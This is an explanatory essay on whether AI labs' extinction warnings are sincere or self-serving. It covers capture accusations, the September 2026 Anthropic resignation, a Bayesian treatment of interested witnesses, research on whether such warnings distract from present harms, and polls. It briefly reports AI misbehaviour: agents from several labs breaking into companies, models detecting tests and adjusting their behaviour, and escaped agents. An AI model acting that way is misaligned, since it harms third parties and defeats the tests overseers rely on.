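OpenAI's record does not fit Ng and LeCun's capture claim well. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, but in 2024 his company opposed the first American bill that would have acted on it seriously. That looks more like the behaviour Olson describes, in which a company gives up nothing by warning. Anthropic's record fits the capture claim better, because it warned and backed laws. But those laws exempt the small companies that Sacks wanted to protect. Amodei made this point in his reply to Sacks, and added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

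Ng has a good answer about the thresholds. A start-up with ten employees may build its product on a large model that Meta gives away. If the law makes Meta liable for whatever strangers do with that model, Meta may stop giving it away, which would hurt the start-up even though the law doesn't apply to it. This was a reasonable objection to SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. It is weaker against SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The accusers also had their own interests. LeCun was working for Meta, then the best-known maker of free models, and Sacks is a technology investor.

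By 2026 Amodei was asking for much heavier rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that AI moves much faster than political institutions. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, a summary by the blogger ypyl (2026), lists his main demand as mandatory outside testing for models above a certain level of computing power, with a government able to block unsafe releases. Only rich companies could easily pay for such tests, which fits the capture claim. But a power to block releases threatens the company with the most advanced model first, and in September that was arguably Anthropic. Amodei also opposes broad preemption, as thezvi notes, meaning a federal law that would cancel the states' own AI laws. A company hoping to deal with one friendly regulator would probably support such a law.

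### Who gains from a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and wrote that Anthropic had long talked about AI's risks even when this got it accused of hype and regulatory capture. His call revived the charge in another form. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission to slow down, or that their motives were purely altruistic, according to a Fox News column that Formosa Deportiva republished in Spanish as *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*.

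Dave Karpf, a historian of technology politics, thinks Amodei may well be sincere but still distrusts the arrangement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market as it prepared to list its shares. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and for that reason he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

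Whether a slowdown protects the leading lab depends on its design. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If every lab agrees to work at half speed, the rival needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader can sell the better product for longer. If the labs instead agree on a ceiling that nobody may pass, the rival catches up and the lead disappears. Amodei's proposal to slow the rate of improvement is closer to the first arrangement, while the limit on perplexity that OpenAI floated in November is closer to the second.

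Competitors' reactions don't settle whether the plan was simply a way to preserve the current ranking of companies. If it were, the companies lower down should have resisted it, but Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were also supportive, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Nadella added, though, that a handful of entities must not control the technology, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against a broad slowdown. A trailing company may also welcome a slowdown because racing is expensive and it isn't winning. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may no longer impress customers much, which would mean that every company loses less by holding back.

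### Choosing which dangers to discuss

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making, thinks AI companies have improved on the tobacco industry's methods. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, begins with a meeting of cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Faced with findings that linked smoking to cancer, they decided to call for more research, a tactic other industries later copied. He argues that AI companies draw attention to possible future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones, which makes the present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones who understand AI well enough to control it.

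Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a pause, but none of the executives among them observed it. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warnings of extinction and praised American companies' voluntary rules in the same speech. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the extinction story worked than that they planned this in secret.

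Time magazine supported his case when it reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. Other parts of the sequence are weaker. The March letter came from the Future of Life Institute, not from an AI company, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign it. The Act became law in 2024 with additional duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which lawmakers had added partly because of such fears. When the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act in late 2025, it mainly cited competitiveness and simpler rules, and had little need to invoke the threat of extinction.

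The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues more broadly that talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful, encourages an arms race with China, and reduces policy to a choice between going faster and going slower. That debate has no obvious place for questions such as who should own AI or whether a hospital should use it at all. This seems right about much of the coverage in 2026. It is less clear that companies escape accountability as a result, since the laws in California and New York grew out of worries about catastrophe and bind the companies that expressed them. Whether the warnings also lead people to neglect present harms is a separate question of fact.

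None of the three explanations can account for where the fear came from, because in several cases people were worried before the companies existed. Turing and Good wrote before there was an AI industry, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded. In its first announcement, in 2015, OpenAI warned of how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly", when it was a nonprofit with nothing to sell. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Others who warn have no AI company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Yudkowsky wants the whole industry shut down.

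The history doesn't rule out that the companies amplified an existing fear because it was profitable. Academics and campaigners also have books to sell and grants to win. But anyone who argues that the companies made the danger up has to explain why so many people believed in it before there was any money in doing so.

### A resignation in September

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Within days the post had about 170 million views.

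Coxon anticipated the claim that such warnings are advertising. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." In his account, executives understate their fear to the press, using sensible-sounding words, and admit it in private.

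Earlier researchers had resigned with similar messages, and their employers mostly said nothing. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic was doing what it could but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger added that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, plausibly argues that these replies did more than the original message to make the thread spread.

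Coxon reported a belief that AI could kill everyone by about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. Commentators who shortened Hubinger's estimate to "this decade" made it considerably more alarming.

Hubinger's reply is hard to read as advertising. A company that sells itself on safety would like the public to hear that the technology is terrifying and that the company has the answer. Hubinger conveyed the danger but said the company did not have the answer.

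Amodei partly agreed too. On 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but he presented the resignation as a complaint about the whole industry. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he said that Coxon regarded Anthropic as the most responsible player. This is compatible with Coxon's statement that neither company was acting responsibly, since a company can be more responsible than its competitors and still not be responsible enough. Amodei also said there was some chance of things going wrong, though not such a high one, and that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology.

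They differed most about what to do. Coxon thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and that no private company should decide by itself to begin the most dangerous stage. Amodei wanted outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then coordination between companies, then between governments, while training continued. paddo concludes that they never disagreed about the danger, only about who should control AI development. That goes slightly too far, because someone who thinks the danger is smaller has more reason to continue development.

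Coxon's critics looked into his background. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, was surprised that Coxon could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". Coxon joined Anthropic in May and seems to have spent about four months there, though some accounts say less than two. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety advocacy and has invested in Anthropic. The news site Pirate Wires then found that a communications firm with AI safety clients had been arranging interviews for Coxon. He had told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* quotes his answer as "Not at all".

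If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was misleading, which is a fair reason to treat his other statements about himself with more care. Both Townhall and Pirate Wires more or less accept that this has little bearing on the danger. A sincere person with one chance to be heard would also want a planned press campaign. The colleagues who confirmed his account still worked at Anthropic and did not need his publicist.

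Coxon's finances suggest otherwise. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept shares in OpenAI, and his warning could have harmed that company or, if Serazio is right, helped it.

### The man who sells the chips

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. He told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and called the warnings irresponsible and not grounded in science. He accepted that AI safety was a legitimate concern, but considered it a matter for engineers working under existing laws. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes him reasoning that the claims made no sense to him, so the people making them must want something else.

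That inference works only for someone who already knows the warnings are false. Huang also said he didn't know what the motives were. Even if his answer about 2030 is true, it doesn't contradict Hubinger's estimate, which was for the next ten years.

Huang had better grounds for suspecting that the companies wanted relief from existing laws rather than more laws. His examples were product liability and unauthorised access to computers, and Amodei's essay didn't ask for exemptions from those laws. But Amodei did ask for antitrust waivers so that labs could legally agree on a pace. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look a lot like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for such an exemption before acting.

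Huang has at least as large a stake as the people he criticises. A slowdown would probably reduce the demand for chips that had made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, worth $5.3 trillion. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, CBS News asked him why Americans should trust him. He answered that Nvidia's success depends on customers using AI safely, an argument Amodei could also make about Anthropic.

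### What an insider is in a position to know

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, objected that asking Coxon about extinction is like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, was dismayed that so few journalists asked why people who build AI should be authorities on the fate of humanity. He thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and that an interviewer who can only say "Wow" has accepted it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders know very little about the fields where they expect catastrophe, and that someone who has spent three years training language models may have no idea how hard it is to spread a disease.

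These are strong objections to the probability. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but even he considers all such numbers wild guesses. Hubinger's job doesn't give him data on past extinctions from which to calculate a probability.

But Coxon mostly reported things that an insider can know. He was well placed to hear what his colleagues believed, and three of them publicly agreed with him. He could also see how models behave in the laboratory, and he told Axios that they now routinely detect when somebody is testing them and take it into account. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but found his account of how people at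 the labs think plausible and disturbing.

An air-conditioning technician is a poor authority on the climate but an excellent witness if the question is what goes on inside the building.

### How much an interested witness should count

A company may be right about a danger even if it benefits from warning people about it. The sensible response is to check the evidence, and where people can do that, as they could with the flaws that Mythos found, the company's motive hardly matters. Nobody can yet examine a superintelligence, so people judging a warning about one have to consider how likely the company would have been to give the same warning if there were no danger.

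Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, makes this exact:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not real).

These numbers are invented for illustration. A reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A company that profits from sounding powerful would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Its warning is therefore 80 ÷ 60 = 1.33 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. After the warning, the reader's odds rise to 1.33 to 9, or about a 13% chance.

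A particular employee who would lose money and a career by speaking out might have a 5% chance of resigning with a warning if the danger is real and a 1% chance if it isn't. The warning is five times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. This result depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so it doesn't matter that both are small.

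| What the reader hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains from warning issues one | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| One employee, whom the reader chose in advance, resigns with a warning | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| At least one of 3,000 employees resigns with a warning | Almost 100% | 95% | 10.5% |
| A supplier that would lose from a slowdown denies the danger | 90% | 95% | 9.5% |

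The third row gives the best reply to anyone shaken by Coxon's resignation. AI companies employ thousands of people, so somebody will resign in alarm whether or not the danger is real, and nobody had picked Coxon out beforehand. Suppose each of 3,000 employees has a 0.5% chance of resigning in alarm if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Any particular employee's resignation is still five times as likely if the danger is real. But the chance that at least one employee resigns is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, even if there is no danger, so the news that somebody has resigned raises the reader's estimate of the chance that the danger is real only from 10% to 10.5%.

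A reader could, however, learn a lot from the number of people who resign. On the same assumptions, about 15 would go if the danger were real and about three if it weren't. The reply therefore works against a single dramatic exit but not against resignations by a large share of the staff. The 1,300 or so AI workers who asked in July for the tools to slow development are better evidence of widespread worry than Coxon is, though signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

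Hubinger's statements are also hard to dismiss with this reply. A reader who wanted to know how Anthropic's alignment work was going would have chosen to ask him without knowing what he would say. He also spoke against his employer's interest when he admitted that it had no plan. Still, people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely than others to go into alignment research, so someone in his job might well give a high number even if the true risk were small.

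Coxon and Hubinger are also not independent witnesses. They worked at the same company, read the same research and talked to many of the same people, so a mistake in their shared view would affect both warnings. If the warnings were independent, and each were five times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, together they would raise a reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 74%. Because they are not independent, the increase should be smaller.

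The same arithmetic explains why Huang's denial should hardly reassure anyone. He would probably have made it either way.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are, because a company that didn't believe its own warnings would be less willing to lose money over them. After its agents misbehaved, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi, who follows the company closely, finds that it sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases it had less choice than it appeared to.

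## The claim that warnings distract from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to future AI catastrophe reduces attention to harms AI causes now. Some people who hold it think AI companies encourage the distraction, but the hypothesis could be true even if every warning were sincere.

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (February 2024). They want regulators to look at harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, misinformation, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also describe software that helps employers underpay their staff, and contractors who do repetitive and often traumatic work labelling data so that chatbots don't produce toxic text. The Boston Globe's *AI’s future worries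 us. So does AI’s present* (2023) describes the wrongful arrest of Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta, who spent nearly a week in jail after a facial recognition system misidentified him as a purse thief in a state he had never visited.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the research institute DAIR, has made a similar argument since at least March 2023. That month, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited a paper she and Bender had written with two colleagues. The four replied that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that AI's harms are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations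 that deploy automated systems. Gebru made a similar case after Coxon's resignation, in an October interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

Some people who warn about catastrophe do rank present harms lower. CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 why he hadn't spoken up when Google forced Gebru out in 2020. He answered that her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. The Boston Globe piece criticises this remark, although it was written by research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement.

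### Ten days of hearings

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) argues that warnings about superintelligence could distract policymakers from present harms. Policymakers could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but their limited attention, money and political capital force them to choose. The licences that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 were only for future systems, and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that summer covered only models more powerful than any then available. O'Shaughnessy adds that treating AI as a security problem moves decisions into forums such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups have no seat.

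This argument depends on whether warnings increase the total attention AI gets. Suppose a legislative committee holds ten days of hearings on AI a year, all on present harms, and warnings then persuade it to spend six days on catastrophe. If the total stays at ten days, present harms get four. If the committee adds six days, present harms still get ten but fall from 100% to 63% of the agenda, so a critic who looks at shares and a defender who looks at days could both be right.

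*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, expects total attention to AI harms to grow, because one worry about AI tends to make people take others seriously. That is plausible for a newspaper, which can run more stories about AI and fewer about other subjects, but less so for a regulator with a fixed staff.

### Five headlines

The main test of whether warnings about superintelligent AI distract the public from present harms is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

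One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short lead text. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

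The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The number in brackets is the P value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so these P values are corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
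|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines about existential risk raised participants' concern about it by about a quarter of a point. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose. In every group, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

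The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. It didn't recur in June, when the experiment had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the ten-point scales, so a real fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any measure of present harms. This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care much less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes probably didn't want to defend the warnings either, because she called existential risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

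The experiments are weaker evidence about competition for attention. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, but legislators have limited time for hearings and must choose between topics. The first two experiments also included a ranking, which forced a choice, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings. Participants also read five headlines once, while a newspaper reader in 2026 has seen such headlines for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

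Nobody seems to have published a replication. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts the result as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis that applies to individuals, but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation still open.

### What lawmakers wrote down

High-level meetings provide some of the best evidence that warnings distract from present harms. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 held four roundtables on risks. Three dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one with threats to democracy, human rights and equality. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies and governments do deal with them.

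Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, went through the distraction argument premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered present harms, including bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT probably caused both the boom in AI investment and the fear of extinction, so the fear need not have caused the boom. They grant that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, and the paper's examples are a small selection.

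*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger count, covering 684 proposed and enacted federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security holes in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
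| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 (19%) | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |

Bender and Hanna are right that federal documents neglect workers. But the documents mention AI pursuing its own goals about as rarely, so that worry can't have taken up much space. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-copying as well as weapons, and some of those 123 documents probably reflect fears of catastrophe, but privacy appears more often.

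Hung and colleagues suggest that privacy and security get attention because they fit categories that regulators already use, whereas harm to workers spreads across many sectors and nobody is clearly responsible for it. If so, harm to workers would be neglected even without warnings of extinction.

The count leaves out general laws, such as older bans on discrimination, and a bill that died in committee counts as much as an executive order. The MIT project that produced the classifications used a language model, and MIT warns that the model sometimes marks a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. The count also can't show what lawmakers would have written if nobody had warned them about catastrophe.

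State AI laws mostly address harms that people already experience. Health care and chatbots were among the most common subjects in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen of them regulate companion chatbots, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. Only Illinois was about to enact a full safety law for the most advanced models, though Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at the companies that build them.

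Yet Brennen also reports a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, after Colorado cut back its 2024 law. Bender, Hanna and Gebru would have feared this loss most, but laws about catastrophe probably did not cause it, because states passed so few of them. Brennen suggests that federal pressure affected which subjects states chose. President Trump's December 2025 order threatened state AI laws but exempted those on child safety and data centres, and states then legislated heavily on both, so present harms evidently compete with each other for attention too.

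A smaller study, Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), suggests the opposite. Franklin scored 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3 on how well they cover 29 kinds of risk. The average was 0.64. Alignment and control scored highest, at 1.04, which still means little more than a mention, while economic and societal risks scored close to zero. Franklin's explanation, which resembles Hung and colleagues', is that AI labs already work on alignment, but protecting workers would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. Alignment may be covered so much better here than in the federal documents because the 21 instruments include companies' own policies as well as public rules.

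There is only early evidence on whether the warnings drew money away from work on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. Ford's yearly funding for DAIR also rose, from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These figures are evidence against an immediate loss of funding, but they cover only a few donors and none of the years since.

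The evidence that warnings distract newsrooms from present harms consists mostly of complaints. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists in the autumn of 2026 ignored the industry's critics or put them in a "sceptics box". That may well be true of those weeks. To test whether coverage of present harms fell as a result, somebody would have to count stories about wrongful arrests or underpaid data workers before and after each wave of warnings.

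### The complaint in reverse

Other people complain that present harms crowd out preparation for larger ones. In 2023, a Nature editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to that editorial, and its title suggests the usual argument that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in September 2026, argues from events instead. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic revealed that its agents had broken into four companies, and Meta revealed that its agents had broken into one.

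More than twice as many federal documents mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals, so if document counts measured neglect, the complaint that present harms distract from extinction risk would be the stronger one. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a forum post that collects arguments from both sides, includes the related point that laws against present harms already exist, while few rules address extinction. But existing laws didn't keep Reid out of jail. Document counts also don't show that work on discrimination caused the low count for misalignment, or that fear of extinction caused the low count for labour. The federal count ends before summer 2026, and Brennen notes that by July the Trump administration had restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds.

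Much of this dispute is about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy will regard even one day of hearings on it as wasted, while someone who puts the chance at 10% will think six days far too few. So they could agree on how the committee spent its time and still disagree about whether it was distracted. Many experts don't choose one side. When Saeri and colleagues asked which three risks worried respondents most over the next five years, disinformation got 22.1% of the votes and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

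### One auditor, two tests

The fellows who wrote in the Boston Globe think both kinds of harm arise because companies profit from putting their own interests ahead of everyone else's. If so, some remedies should help with both. An essay in TIME proposes independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch a system undermining human control. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that work on present problems, such as military misuse, can prevent later catastrophes, because a flawed and not very intelligent AI connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions.

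Audits for bias and audits for loss of control overlap only in part. Both need a law that gives outside auditors access and protects them from retaliation by the company, but they need different people and different tests. An auditor looking for bias compares how often a system misidentifies people of different races, while one looking for loss of control has to find out whether a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. A legislature could fund one kind of audit and neglect the other.

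Incident reporting has the same limitation. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, which would help regulators learn about escaped agents. Those laws would not have required anyone to report Reid's arrest, because they do not cover facial recognition systems. Legislators could write a reporting law that covers both kinds of incident.

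## What the public believes and whom it trusts

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, regardless of how pollsters ask the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five recent surveys for the research site Our World in Data and found this pattern in all of them. When Pew Research Center offered a middle answer in June, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. When Ipsos offered no middle answer in October, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good.

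Roser used only surveys with random samples, because polls of people who volunteer for online panels can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a random sample. Some of the most direct questions about extinction come from online polls, including some by the company YouGov, so their exact figures may be inaccurate.

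### Worried, but about other things first

The most quoted figure on extinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 1,202 adults in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%). Other polls suggest that fewer Americans than that expect AI to kill everyone or consider this one of the country's main problems.

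Concern is how worried people are about something, probability is how likely they think it is, and salience is how it ranks against their other problems. A father may worry a lot about a car hitting his daughter, think it very unlikely, and name the rent as the family's biggest problem.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll for the magazine The Argument that measured both how likely voters think it is that AI could end humanity and how much they care. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll on the size of the risk. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers the October Ipsos survey, which also included a question about extinction.

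| What the poll measured | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, 1,202 adults |
| Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov, March 2026 |
| Probability that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% say it is likely | Jain, 29 May to 3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters |
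| Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Politico, in Blaze Media, 13 to 15 September 2026, 2,064 adults |
| Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% say it is high | ABC News, 9 to 13 October 2026, 2,545 adults |
| Salience of AI as a political issue | 6% put it in their top two | Jain, same poll as above |

The two questions about concern produced very different answers, although YouGov's covered every technology and Quinnipiac's only AI. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, but has less reason to worry that a technology *will* end the human race. Roser's statement that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival is probably a fair reading, as long as "a risk" can mean a very small one.

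Questions about probability produce lower figures, about a quarter to a third of the public if answers of "moderate" risk are excluded. Even these figures may overstate what people expect. In YouGov's 2023 poll on possible causes of human extinction, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Few of the people who gave that answer about aliens can be estimating probability the way a superforecaster would.

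Even fewer voters treat AI as a leading issue. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI likely, but most of them, 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so make up roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, roughly one in eighteen (about 4% of all voters) ranked AI in the top two. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but people who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

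Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Each voter could choose only two issues, and the price of food is an immediate problem. Some may also think caring is useless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press in a conversation about AI and the *Terminator* films, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Others may have answered "likely" without believing it in any way that affects what they do.

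The same people can rate an issue as very important when they don't have to choose between issues. In a poll for the Associated Press, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers. A politician might conclude from that question alone that control of AI could win an election, or from Jain's ranking alone that it can be ignored.

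Extinction ranks low in public concern, even among the dangers of AI. In the October survey, 33% saw a high risk of AI causing extinction, compared with 73% for hacking secure computer systems, 65% for eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for greater inequality. AI researchers answered similarly when University College London asked what worried them most.

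### Before and after the September warnings

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown four days later. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented the Politico poll as following such warnings. The dates fit, but a single poll can't show that the warnings changed anyone's mind, which would require asking similar questions before and after them.

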